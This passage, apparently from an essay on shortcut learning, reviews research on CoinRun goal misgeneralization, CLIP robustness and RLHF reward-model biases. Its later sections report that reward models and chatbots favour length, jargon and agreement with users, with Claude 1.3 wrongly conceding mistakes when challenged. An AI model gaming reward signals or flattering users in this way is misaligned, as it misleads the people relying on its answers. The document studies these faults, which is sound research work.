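Stuart Armstrong's group at the company Aligned AI turned this problem into a benchmark called HappyFaces, which closely resembles the original dispute. Its pictures show smiling and non-smiling faces with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written across them. In the labelled set, every smiling face has "HAPPY" written on it and every other face has "SAD". An unlabelled set contains all four combinations of expression and word.

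A classifier trained on the labelled set could learn either to recognize expressions or to read the words. An ordinary network might well learn to read, since the word is more prominent than the mouth. To solve the benchmark, an algorithm must find both classifiers. As in Lee and colleagues' method, a person then resolves the ambiguity, here by deciding how to label a picture such as a smiling face marked "SAD".

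The labelled and unlabelled sets correspond to Yudkowsky's Dataset 1 and Dataset 2. An algorithm that found both of his classifications could show someone a molecular smiley face to find out whether it counts. Hibbard would have said no, which would have given the algorithm information that its original examples lacked.

HappyFaces is easier than Yudkowsky's problem in two ways, however. First, its designers knew there were two features to find and made both conspicuous, whereas Yudkowsky's unlabelled items can be classified in far more ways than a person has time to consider. Second, the designers put the revealing combinations of features in the unlabelled set. Yudkowsky's Dataset 2 contains molecular smiley faces only because he had thought of them. Someone who hadn't would have to rely on the unlabelled data including them by chance, or on the algorithm inventing them.

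### The coin at the end of the level

The same ambiguity can arise when a system learns from rewards instead of labels. CoinRun, the video game mentioned earlier, gives the player a reward for touching a coin and places obstacles and monsters in the way. In the experiment by Langosco and colleagues, described in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the coin was always at the right-hand end of each training level, next to a wall. Two reward rules fit that training equally well:

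- The player earns 1 for first touching the coin, and nothing otherwise.
- The player earns 1 for first reaching the right-hand end, and nothing otherwise.

The designers wanted the program to get the coin. When they put the coin in random places, the trained program generally ignored it and went to the end of the level. They distinguished this from a failure of skill, in which the program dies or gets stuck before reaching either the coin or the end. A program that avoids every monster and runs past the coin still has its skills, but it uses them to reach the end of the level instead. Its mistake looks more like a wrong goal than a wrong label, though it has the same origin as a shortcut in a classifier.

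The program's score can be misleading here too. In *CoinRun* (2023), a study from Armstrong's group, a program trained in this way on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a baseline program got it in 55.50%, because a player often touches the coin by accident. The researchers suggest that better avoidance of monsters and lava could explain the entire difference of 3.63 points. When they looked at what the program did, they found that it didn't seek out the coin and kept moving past it.

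The program's behaviour alone can't establish whether its network had a feature for coins, just as behaviour couldn't settle the equivalent question for Waterbirds before the researchers removed the backgrounds. But the experiments do show that a little variation in training was enough to change the behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and varied how far the coin could move. When training levels placed the coin anywhere in their rightmost 20%, the program learned to find coins anywhere in a level.

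That result is encouraging for people who blame narrow data, because the program applied the intended rule well beyond the positions it had trained on. Here the designers supplied the missing information by moving the coin. They could do this because they already knew that the coin and the end of the level were different things, and because a game can generate as many new levels as they need.

### Naming the cue for a language model

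Two methods from 2025 let developers correct a language model's training without collecting examples that separate the cue from the intended feature. Both apply to fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples.

In concept ablation fine-tuning, researchers find patterns of activity inside the model that represent an unwanted concept and remove them during training, so the model has to fit the examples without using that concept. A person supplies the missing information by examining what each pattern responds to and deciding which ones to remove. Like retraining the last layer, this method depends on the intended feature already being present in the model. But it intervenes before the model comes to rely on the shortcut, and it requires someone to recognize the unwanted concept in the model's internal activity.

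In inoculation prompting, developers explicitly ask for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts, then leave that instruction out when they use the model. For example, if friendly reviews in the training set happen to mention the décor, developers might tell the model to give high scores to reviews that mention it. This instruction supplies information that the examples lack. The model can fit the examples by following it, so it is less likely to adopt the habit in general.

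Writing a sentence takes much less work than collecting thousands of group labels, and a model that already represents décor and quality can use one. But the developer can only name a cue that someone has noticed, whereas Lee and colleagues' method can sometimes reveal an unnoticed one.

### Training a model to agree with itself

It would be more convenient if the model could supply the missing information itself. Consistency training makes a model's answers agree across samples or phrasings of a question, usually without human labels. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested whether such training removes faults that they had deliberately trained into language models with 7 to 70 billion adjustable weights.

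One of these faults was a shortcut. The models learned to score restaurant reviews from examples in which those that mentioned "ambiance" tended to have scores of 3 or 4. In the test, the researchers reversed the relationship. Five of the consistency methods created new training labels from a model's own output. In one, the model wrote three answers and the method kept the one the model gave the highest probability. In another, the model reviewed and improved its draft.

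These five methods did not systematically change how much the models relied on the shortcut. Reliance fell in half of 173 runs, as one would expect by chance, and each method changed the error rate by less than 4 points on average. This is unsurprising, because a model that scores reviews partly by their mentions of ambiance will do the same when it writes its own labels, and making those labels more consistent adds no information about which feature people meant.

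Two other methods trained a model to respond the same way whether or not a prompt contained a misleading cue. These methods do require people to identify the cue and write the pairs of prompts. One method reduced the shortcut in 70% of 20 runs and the other in only 30%, and neither result differed significantly from chance.

Another fault, which Africa and Mani describe as sycophancy (a tendency to agree with the user), came from fully confounded data. In the training examples, users proposed the greatest common divisor of two numbers and asked whether they were right. The users were always right, and the model always confirmed it. A model could fit these examples by checking the arithmetic or by agreeing with everyone. The researchers then tested the models on users who were wrong.

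Consistency training usually made this fault worse, reducing it in only 25% of 174 runs. Africa and Mani suggest that agreeing with the user is a stable habit that survives changes of wording and sampling, so a method that rewards stability reinforces it. Part of the effect seems to come from how the methods select or revise answers, because the fault hardly changed when the researchers trained each model on one of its own answers to each question.

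Earlier training affected the result here, as it had for the birds. In the base versions of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, consistency training increased the rate of agreement with wrong answers by 19.8 points on average. In the versions Meta had already trained to follow instructions, partly on human feedback, the average change was close to zero.

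## Whether larger models and broader data remove shortcuts

Many of the networks in the last two sections were small or had trained on only a few thousand pictures. People who blame shortcuts on small models and narrow data predict that larger networks trained on more varied examples will rely on shortcuts less. Researchers have since tested networks hundreds of times as large, but these usually also train on data from more varied sources, and often have a different objective (the quantity that training minimizes). A study can show which difference matters only if it changes one and keeps the others fixed.

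Adding more data is also different from adding broader data. Extra pictures from the same camera traps did little to improve the performance of Beery and colleagues' networks at new locations.

### Shape and texture in larger networks

The most striking sign of improvement comes from the cue-conflict pictures in the texture dispute, which combine one object's shape with another's texture. Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, trained the network ViT-22B on about 4 billion pictures and then trained it further on ImageNet. One version followed shape in 87% of its decisions, the highest figure recorded for a vision model at the time. The figure is 96% for people and was 20% to 30% for most other vision models.

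The result fits the optimistic prediction but doesn't show that size caused it. ViT-22B had hundreds of times as many weights as the ResNet-50 in the original texture study and about 3,000 times as many training pictures, but it also had a different design. A vision transformer divides a picture into small squares and can combine information from any of them at every layer, whereas a convolutional network starts with small neighbourhoods. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) found that design can matter by itself. Among networks trained on ImageNet, a convolutional network with very large filters followed shape much more than similar networks with small ones, and more than a transformer that could only combine nearby squares.

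Larger models also don't always rely more on shape. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) compared two related models with 5 billion and 8 billion weights. The larger one was more accurate but followed shape significantly less often. Burgert and colleagues' objection applies to all these figures too, since a preference between conflicting cues doesn't show how well a network would perform without one of them.

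ViT-e, a smaller model with about 4 billion weights, was trained on the same pictures as ViT-22B, so comparing the two is a better test of size. Dehghani and colleagues froze both networks and trained a new last layer for each on ImageNet. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, the larger network scored 89.5% and the smaller one 89.3%. On ObjectNet, where familiar objects appear at odd angles and against random backgrounds, the scores were 74.3% and 71.5%. Size therefore helped with unfamiliar scenes, though it hardly changed the score on ordinary pictures. But ObjectNet varies too many things at once to show that the larger network relied less on backgrounds in particular.

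The researchers also trained classifiers to recognize smiles, using the celebrity photographs in CelebA and features from networks of several sizes. For each classifier, they compared the share of women labelled as smiling with the share of men. Network size alone did not change the difference between these shares. The difference is poor evidence of a shortcut, because a perfect smile detector would also produce it if the women in the photographs smile more often. The gap between a classifier's accuracy on women and on men is more informative, and it was smaller for ViT-22B than for the smaller networks.

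### Why CLIP copes better with unfamiliar pictures

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million pictures and their captions. It has one network for pictures and one for text. A contrastive objective trains them to make a picture's features match those of its own caption more closely than those of other captions. To classify a picture, CLIP chooses the closest match among phrases such as "a photo of a vulture", so it needs no further training on labelled examples.

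On ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of ImageNet's test pictures, most ImageNet-trained networks lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy and CLIP loses about 6. To separate this kind of advantage from ordinary accuracy, researchers fit a curve *β* that predicts an ImageNet network's score on a shifted test from its score on ImageNet. They then define

effective robustness = (score on the shifted test) − *β*(score on ImageNet).

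A typical network that scores 75% on ImageNet would score about 63% on ImageNetV2. A CLIP model with the same ImageNet score would get about 69%, so its effective robustness would be about 6 points.

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes of CLIP's advantage: the number of training pictures, their source, the captions, the phrases used in testing, and the contrastive objective.

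To test the effect of captions, they found the original Flickr titles, tags and descriptions of 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained one network on these texts with CLIP's method and another on the usual labels for the same pictures. The two had about the same effective robustness, far below that of OpenAI's CLIP model. Starting with OpenAI's trained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

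Fang and colleagues then kept the source of the pictures and removed most of the language. CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of nearly 15 million captioned photographs, have more effective robustness than ImageNet networks. The researchers started with a network trained to match altered copies of the same picture, using these photographs without their captions. They trained it to recognize ImageNet's categories using the 1.7 million photographs whose title or description contained exactly one category name. The network scored 35.7% on ImageNet, compared with 37.9% for CLIP, and its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's.

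The other possible causes had little effect on robustness. More than a hundred combinations of test phrases gave no real gain, and contrastive objectives without captions gave little or none when the training pictures came from ImageNet. Earlier research had found that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. OpenAI's researchers had found that CLIP's size and design did not affect its effective robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded that the source of the training pictures explains nearly all of CLIP's robustness advantage.

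Their experiments are good evidence that the source of the data matters, but weaker evidence that breadth is the reason. They describe the web pictures as more diverse, but they compared whole datasets, which also differ in other ways. For example, web collections may include more pictures like those in the tests, such as sketches. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) checked this by removing pictures from a web collection until the rest resembled the tests no more closely than ImageNet does. Accuracy fell most on sketches (by 11% in relative terms) and artistic renditions (6%), so close resemblance seems to explain only a small part of the web data's advantage.

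These tests also measure robustness in general, of which avoiding shortcuts is one part. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) tested shortcuts more directly in 89 models. It ranked the pictures in each class by how strongly spurious cues appear and compared accuracy at the two ends of the ranking. CLIP's effective robustness on this test fell significantly when the researchers kept its picture network unchanged but trained a new last layer on ImageNet. Training the last layer on a little narrow data can therefore undo some of the benefit of broad data, just as training it on a little balanced data helped Kirichenko and colleagues' bird classifiers. The models also tended to have trouble with the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models, which suggests a shared cause.

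### Animals on unusual backgrounds

Researchers chose many of the usual shifted tests because ImageNet networks failed them, so the tests may miss shortcuts that a model picks up from web data. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) instead built a test around CLIP's failures. They collected animal photographs from iNaturalist, a website where people record wildlife, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They ran one CLIP model on the photographs and kept the 45 kinds of animal for which its accuracy varied by more than 5 percentage points between backgrounds. For each animal, the test contains the backgrounds on which that model did best and worst. The model recognized 88% of vultures against the sky and 42% of those in trees.

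The researchers used one model to choose the best and worst backgrounds, which guarantees a large gap for that model. So when they compared model sizes and datasets, they left out models that shared its design or training data. The table gives some of their results for models released between 2021 and 2023. In the last column, I divided each model's error rate on unusual backgrounds by its error rate on usual ones.

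| Model | Training data | Usual background | Unusual background | Drop | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 1.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 85.7% | 73.1% | 12.6 | 1.9 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 1.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's 400 million pictures | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 | 2.0 |
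| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B, filtered | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 | 1.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | DFN-2B, filtered | 90.8% | 80.6% | 10.2 | 2.1 |

In the first four rows, the data is fixed and the drop shrinks by almost half as the models get larger. The ViT-L/14 rows keep the size fixed and vary the data. Careful filtering helped more than quantity, since the model trained on DataComp's 1 billion pictures had a much smaller drop than the one trained on LAION's 2 billion.

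The ratios are less encouraging, because an unusual background roughly doubled the error rate in every row. The largest model made fewer than half as many errors as the smallest on usual backgrounds, and about half as many on unusual ones. Larger models and cleaner data reduced both kinds of error, but by this measure they did not especially reduce errors associated with the background. Wang, Lin and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold for effective robustness. The smaller drop in accuracy matters more to someone who uses the classifier, but the ratio is better evidence of whether the larger models have changed the rule they follow.

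Networks trained on ImageNet alone did better than might be expected. A ViT-B/16 trained this way had a drop of 10.0 points, half that of the same design trained on LAION-2B. This suggests that web data contain different spurious correlations from ImageNet's. It doesn't show that narrow data are safer, because the researchers picked the backgrounds to be hard for CLIP.

Two later papers give reasons to doubt that the backgrounds cause the whole drop. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) separated the animals from their backgrounds before classifying them. For some models the gap hardly changed, staying at around 10 points for one trained on DataComp and 6 for another trained on filtered data. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes the errors mainly to differences in viewpoint and scale and to confusion between similar animals. A vulture in a tree, for example, has its wings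 folded and may be partly hidden. The remaining gap in the best models may therefore have little to do with backgrounds.

Waterbirds is a better test in this respect, because its makers pasted similar birds onto both kinds of background. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP correctly classified 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% of those on land. So this CLIP model relied on backgrounds, despite its 400 million training pictures. The paper's own model, trained on 12 million pictures, was less sensitive to backgrounds.

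### Traces left by cameras and compression

A network can use cues that people can't see, as well as visible ones like backgrounds. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, studied traces that cameras and image software leave in a picture's pixels. JPEG compression, for example, makes files smaller by discarding fine detail, and its settings determine how much. If photographs in one category tend to come from similar cameras or websites, these traces help predict the category.

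The researchers measured the association between JPEG settings and image categories on a scale from 0 (none) to 1. It was 0.047 for the standard ImageNet and 0.067 for ImageNet-21k, a larger version with many more categories, so the broader data had a stronger spurious correlation. Networks trained on ImageNet-21k were also more sensitive to the JPEG traces, although their training differed in other minor ways.

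To measure how much the traces interfere with recognition, the researchers classified each test picture by finding the labelled pictures with the most similar features. In one condition, labelled pictures of the right class had the same JPEG settings as the test picture and all the others had different ones. In the other, they reversed this. A network that ignored compression would do equally well in both, so the difference in accuracy measures the interference.

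They then controlled the correlation between class and JPEG setting by assigning each ImageNet class one of 22 settings and recompressing a chosen share of the pictures with the assigned setting and the rest with a random one. As that share rose, compression interfered more with the ResNet-50s trained on the pictures. With no correlation, the networks' features predicted the JPEG setting hardly better than chance. With a strong correlation, the networks recognized ordinary pictures less well, and their features carried more information even about resizing and the make of camera, which the researchers had not tied to the classes.

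A similar experiment used web pictures and CLIP's objective. The topics of web pictures are correlated with camera settings. For instance, pictures with captions about football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than those about plots of land. The researchers made three sets of 6.4 million pictures each, with weak, natural and strong correlations between topics and camera settings. The type of camera consistently interfered more with networks trained on the strongly correlated set, and those trained on the weakly correlated set were best at recognizing objects. The size of the sets, the network and the objective were all the same, so this is strong evidence that the correlation in the data caused the difference.

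Stojnić and colleagues describe the effect as subtle in a ResNet-50 trained on unaltered ImageNet pictures. It is also fairly easy to reduce. Blurring training pictures, changing their colours and converting some to grey made a ResNet-50 much less sensitive and raised its accuracy on sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%. When they trained an extra layer to hide JPEG traces in existing models, sensitivity to other traces fell too. This is reassuring because earlier researchers had found that suppressing one shortcut could strengthen others.

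### Changes to the training objective

The contrastive objective seems to offer little protection against shortcuts. Wang, Lin and colleagues proved that a simplified linear version of CLIP will rely on the background if the background is a strong enough signal and nearly always goes with the caption. They also trained existing CLIP models further on pictures of objects in which each class usually had its own background colour. Training with CLIP's objective made the models no more robust to new colours than ordinary training did, even when the captions named the colour.

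Adversarial training may not help either. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest effective robustness of any group of models. Adversarial training, which removes some of Yudkowsky's "squiggles", can evidently still leave a network dependent on spurious cues.

Self-supervised models, which learn from pictures without labels or captions, look more promising. Stojnić and colleagues found that the DINO family was less sensitive to camera traces, and they think this is because there was no label or caption for the traces to predict. But DINOv2's training also blurs pictures and changes their colours, and these alterations also reduced sensitivity in the ResNet-50 trained with labels. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the training objective or the alterations made the DINO models less sensitive.

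The most direct evidence that an objective can help comes from generative classifiers. An ordinary classifier learns to predict the label *y* from the picture *x*. A generative classifier learns *p*(*x* | *y*), the probability of a picture given its label, and then chooses the label with the highest value of

*p*(*x* | *y*) *p*(*y*).

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) suggests that generative classification discourages shortcuts because the model has to account for the whole input. The researchers used diffusion models (a common kind of image generator) for images and language models for text. They report that these classifiers improved more with scale than ordinary ones did on test data that differed from the training data, without anyone naming the spurious cue in advance.

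A variation on the earlier two-input classifier shows one way this could work. Suppose that shape matches the label in 99% of pictures and background in 95%, that their errors are independent, and that the labels are equally common. When they disagree, shape favours its label by 99 to 1 and background favours the other by 19 to 1, so the combined odds are about 5 to 1 for the label that shape indicates. This calculation doesn't use the strength of the background signal, which misled the ordinary classifier early in training. An ordinary classifier could eventually reach the same odds, but it may first rely on the stronger background signal for a long time.

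This advantage depends on exceptions in the training data, because if shape and background always agreed, a generative classifier would have no basis for favoring one over the other. A classifier that models the whole image also models traces of compression and the camera. Stojnić and colleagues found that networks trained on images generated by Stable Diffusion were about as sensitive to these traces as networks trained on real photographs, which suggests that the generator had learned to reproduce them.

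### Names and facts in language models

In text, a surname can act as a shortcut to facts about a person. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people, each with six details such as a birth city and an employer. The surname determined each detail with probability *ρ*; otherwise the detail was random. They trained language models on texts about half of the people, then taught the models to answer questions about people in the texts and to say "I don't know" about anyone else.

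As *ρ* rose, the models gave fewer correct answers about people in their training data and fewer "I don't know" answers about people who were not in it. Models with 1 billion weights had the same problem as those with 100 million. The paper calls such errors "immune to model scaling", which is too strong a claim because the models spanned only a tenfold range of sizes and were all far smaller than leading models. The surname rule also applied to people outside the training data, so at high values of *ρ* a guess would often have been right, and the models' error was to present it as fact.

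The researchers also gave real factual questions to GPT-5, released in August 2025, and to three open models. They couldn't control *ρ* in this case, so they measured how often the people and things named in a question appear in the same Wikipedia articles as those in the model's answer:

*J* = (articles that mention both) / (articles that mention either).

When *J* was higher, the models stated more confidence and gave the same answer more consistently. That would be reasonable if such answers were more often right. More worryingly, methods for detecting wrong answers worked less well as *J* rose, and in the highest group most were barely better than chance. This part of the study didn't vary model size or change an association to see whether the answer changed.

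Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, did make such changes, but to the inputs of two much older models, BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019), both trained on the MNLI sentence pairs. A language model proposed surface patterns, such as the presence of "never", and wrote a short program to detect each one. The researchers kept the patterns that predicted a label, then had a language model edit sentences to remove a pattern without changing how the two sentences relate. If the classifier's answer changed, it had been using the pattern. BERT used nine of ten patterns and RoBERTa used six.

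RoBERTa is close to BERT in size and design but was trained on much more text before its training on MNLI. This broader earlier training plausibly explains the difference, though RoBERTa's training procedure also changed. Adding more examples of the same kind may instead strengthen shortcuts. Ravuru and Srivastava cite research showing that when the people who write and label examples share a bias, spurious correlations become more pronounced as the dataset grows.

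Their method is also relevant to a problem from the previous section, that somebody has to name the cue before correcting it. They used the detected patterns, rather than hand labels, to group the training examples, then retrained the classifiers' last layers on balanced groups. This raised accuracy on McCoy and colleagues' word-overlap test by up to 12.6 points.

### Comparing size, data and objective

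The table sets out the main comparisons by what the researchers varied. Dates refer to the models.

| Study | Models | Test | Result | What varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dehghani and colleagues | ViT-22B (2023) and earlier networks | Shape against texture | 87% shape, compared with 20–30% for most others | Size, data and design together |
| Dehghani and colleagues | ViT-e (2022) and ViT-22B (2023) | Objects in odd settings | 71.5% and 74.3% correct | Size |
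| Fang and colleagues | CLIP-style and ordinary networks (2021–2022) | Shifted versions of ImageNet | Robustness followed the source of the pictures | Data source and objective, separately |
| Wang, Lin and colleagues | CLIP models (2021–2023) | Animals on unusual backgrounds | Drop fell from 20 to 11 points with size, and from 16 to 9 with filtered data | Size and data, separately |
| Stojnić and colleagues | ResNet-50s (2026) | Compression and camera traces | More distraction with stronger correlations | Correlation in the data |
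| *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* | Generative and ordinary classifiers (2025) | Shifted pictures and text | Generative classifiers improved more with scale | Objective |
| Wang, Dong and colleagues | Small language models (2025) | Invented people | Larger models did no better | Size and correlation, separately |
| Ravuru and Srivastava | BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019) | Edited sentences | Nine patterns used by BERT, six by RoBERTa | Earlier text and training procedure |

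The strongest evidence is that training data affects how much a network relies on shortcuts. When researchers changed the correlations in the data but kept the network and objective fixed, reliance on the cue changed too. The amount of data mattered much less than where it came from and how carefully people had selected it. Larger image models usually relied less on shortcuts, but the gains were uneven, and the small language models showed no gain from size. Among training objectives, only the generative one has good evidence in its favour so far.

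Reliance on shortcuts fell in many of these comparisons but didn't disappear. The studies provide no direct evidence about the leading models of 2026, because the newest leading model in any of them is GPT-5. The only 2026 models in the table are small networks that researchers trained for an experiment.

Some faults also changed in kind. *From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP models handled spurious visual cues better than ordinary linear classifiers did, but were worse at handling text written on a picture and ambiguous words such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine. Larger CLIP models did better, but the researchers still found over 220 failures across the models. Faults like these come from learning from captions. The written words in the HappyFaces benchmark are the same kind of cue as text on a picture, so a model like CLIP might be especially likely to read "HAPPY" instead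 of looking at the face.

Camera traces affected ordinary ResNet-50s as well as large models, so they are probably an old shortcut that researchers have only recently measured. They don't show that scale turns obvious shortcuts into invisible ones. Large collections still contain many such regularities. Stojnić and colleagues cite work by Zhuang Liu and Kaiming He showing that image collections with similar aims remain different enough to tell apart. A network can use those differences only if they also help to predict its labels, and researchers can't check that for a cue they haven't thought to measure.

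## Shortcuts in models trained to predict human approval

Companies now train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method much like Hibbard's plan. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the chatbot then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Reward models are the closest existing counterpart to Hibbard's happiness recognizers, and a shortcut in one can affect any system trained on its scores.

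The designs also differ. A reward model usually starts as a language model already trained on a large amount of text, whereas Hibbard's recognizers were to be relatively simple. His 2001 plan froze the recognizer, but developers can collect new judgements and train again. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), for example, mentions five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each with new training. Developers also usually limit how far this training can move a chatbot from its earlier behaviour, which makes it less likely to give bizarre answers that happen to score well.

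### Learning from comparisons

A reward model gives each answer a score, *r*. Its training data are pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one, and training minimizes the average of

−log σ(*r* of the preferred answer − *r* of the rejected answer).

Here σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)), which turns the difference in scores into a probability that people will prefer the first answer. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer is 2 points ahead, the probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it is 2 points behind, the loss is 2.13. The formula doesn't take into account why someone preferred an answer.

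Suppose every pair contains a long answer and a short one, and raters prefer the long one in 65% of pairs. A judge that scores answers only by length will agree with them 65% of the time. Its loss is lowest when it scores the long answer log(0.65/0.35) ≈ 0.62 higher than the short one, because σ(0.62) ≈ 0.65. These scores give accurate probabilities, but they depend only on length, so a chatbot can raise its score only by writing more.

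The 65% could have different causes. Perhaps the raters want information, and long answers usually contain more of it. Padding an answer with empty sentences would then raise its score but not the raters' opinion of it, so the judge has learned a shortcut. Or perhaps length itself impresses the raters. They would then like the padded answer too, so the judge has predicted their approval correctly and the fault is in the labels. A better learner might avoid the shortcut, but it would reproduce the faulty labels more accurately.

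A shortcut supports the 2008 essay's claim about learning. A reward model that correctly predicts approval supports the essay's claim about goals if maximizing approval produces something people don't want. In an intermediate case, raters mean to reward accuracy but can't tell which answer is accurate. Their examples then fail to convey what they meant, as the claim about learning predicts, but the learner's inductive bias doesn't cause the failure.

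### Length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much RLHF depends on response length. They used three sets of comparisons and trained chatbots with 7 billion weights.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the labels | People comparing answers | Upvotes on a technical forum | Automatic |
| Labels that favour the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
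| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between its scores and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average answer before and after training | 100 and 230 tokens | 203 and 257 tokens | 59 and 94 tokens |
| Gain in score not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

For the last row, the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training. On WebGPT, the scores of these answers hardly improved, and nearly all of the overall gain came from writing longer answers.

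They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for approaching a target length. Language models standing in for human judges preferred the resulting answers to the original chatbot's 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Ordinary RLHF achieved 58%, 58% and 63%. Any preference the judges had for length can't fully explain these results. When the researchers picked the longest of eight answers from the original chatbot, the judges preferred these less often than the formula-trained answers on WebGPT and RLCD, even though they were longer.

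The high correlations in the table don't prove that the reward models learned incorrectly from the labels. The hypothetical judge's scores would follow length perfectly even though raters chose the longer answer only 65% of the time. Removing pairs until long and short answers won equally often provided a better test. On Stack, the correlation disappeared, but the reward model was still right 61.9% of the time. A chatbot trained on this reward model's scores wrote shorter answers than the original, and the judges preferred its answers to those from ordinary RLHF 57% of the time. The ordinary reward model had evidently failed to use other useful features, which is good evidence of a shortcut.

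The results for the other sets are harder to interpret. On WebGPT, the only set in which people compared answers directly, balancing the lengths reduced accuracy to 52.6%, so the model had learned little else from the raters' choices. On RLCD, the correlation was still 0.62 after balancing, so the number of pairs favouring longer answers couldn't explain the correlation. Singhal and colleagues found that reward models' most confident predictions, both right and wrong, tended to follow length. They suggest that a few easy examples may dominate training.

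Length is sometimes a legitimate reason to prefer an answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that part of the association between length and reward reflects real information, which no remedy for length bias should remove.

### Jargon, vagueness and lists

Researchers can distinguish a shortcut from a faulty label by showing people and reward models the same altered answers. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did this for length, lists, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. They used a language model to strengthen one feature of each answer while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For each feature, they had three people judge each of 100 pairs, then compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models.

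The reward models disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of pairs overall, and on more than half of the pairs testing jargon or vagueness. They favoured both features much more than people did. In their training data, when only one answer in a pair contained jargon, the label favoured that answer just 54.4% of the time. The models turned this weak association into a strong preference that people didn't share when jargon was the main difference between two answers. This shortcut supports the claim about learning.

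With lists, by contrast, the reward models seem to have learned a real human preference. When only one answer used a list, the training labels favoured it 65.5% of the time, and people in the new test preferred lists about as often as the reward models scored them higher. A developer who thinks chatbots use too many lists would therefore have to fault the labels or accept that people like lists.

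The reward models chose the more sycophantic answer about as often as people did, but they disagreed with the majority on about 40% of individual pairs. Three chatbots acting as judges, including GPT-4o, chose the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Replacing human raters with such judges could therefore add a bias that the raters didn't have.

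Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models further on pairs in which the rejected answer had been made longer, vaguer or otherwise worse in one of the five ways. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The models had not favoured lists or sycophancy more than people did, so the new examples made them penalise both too much. The people in the test were not the ones who had labelled the training data, so some of the disagreement may be between the two groups of people.

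### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested. One of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged its answer. To find out whether human judgements encourage this, they took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's training data and had GPT-4 describe how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. They then fitted a statistical model to predict people's choices from these features.

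The statistical model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in new pairs, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion weights. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, so the labels already contained a preference for it. But no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favored truthful answers.

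In another experiment, a user stated one of 266 misconceptions, and the possible replies either agreed persuasively or corrected the user. The reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 scored agreement higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. This may partly be because the reward model favored detail, since the bare correction explained nothing. When the correction included an explanation, the reward model usually scored it higher than agreement, but it still scored agreement higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions.

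Crowd-workers usually preferred the explained correction too, and were less reliable on harder misconceptions. They did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so flattery is unlikely to explain their mistakes. They probably couldn't tell which reply was true, especially since the researchers didn't let them look anything up and had selected each agreeable reply from 4,096 attempts to be convincing. This is the intermediate case, in which raters mean to reward accuracy but sometimes choose the wrong answer.

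When Sharma and colleagues began each conversation with a request for truthful answers, the reward model favoured sycophantic replies less, without any new labels. It must have had information about truth that its ordinary scores didn't fully reflect, much as Kirichenko and colleagues' networks could recognize birds but gave too much weight to backgrounds. This doesn't show that the model had learned the raters' preferences incorrectly, though, because training on labels that reward agreement would produce the same weighting.

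### How training amplifies a bias

Optimizing against Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning. But when Sharma and colleagues had the reward model pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier assistant, some kinds decreased. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when to expect an increase. In their analysis, training maximizes

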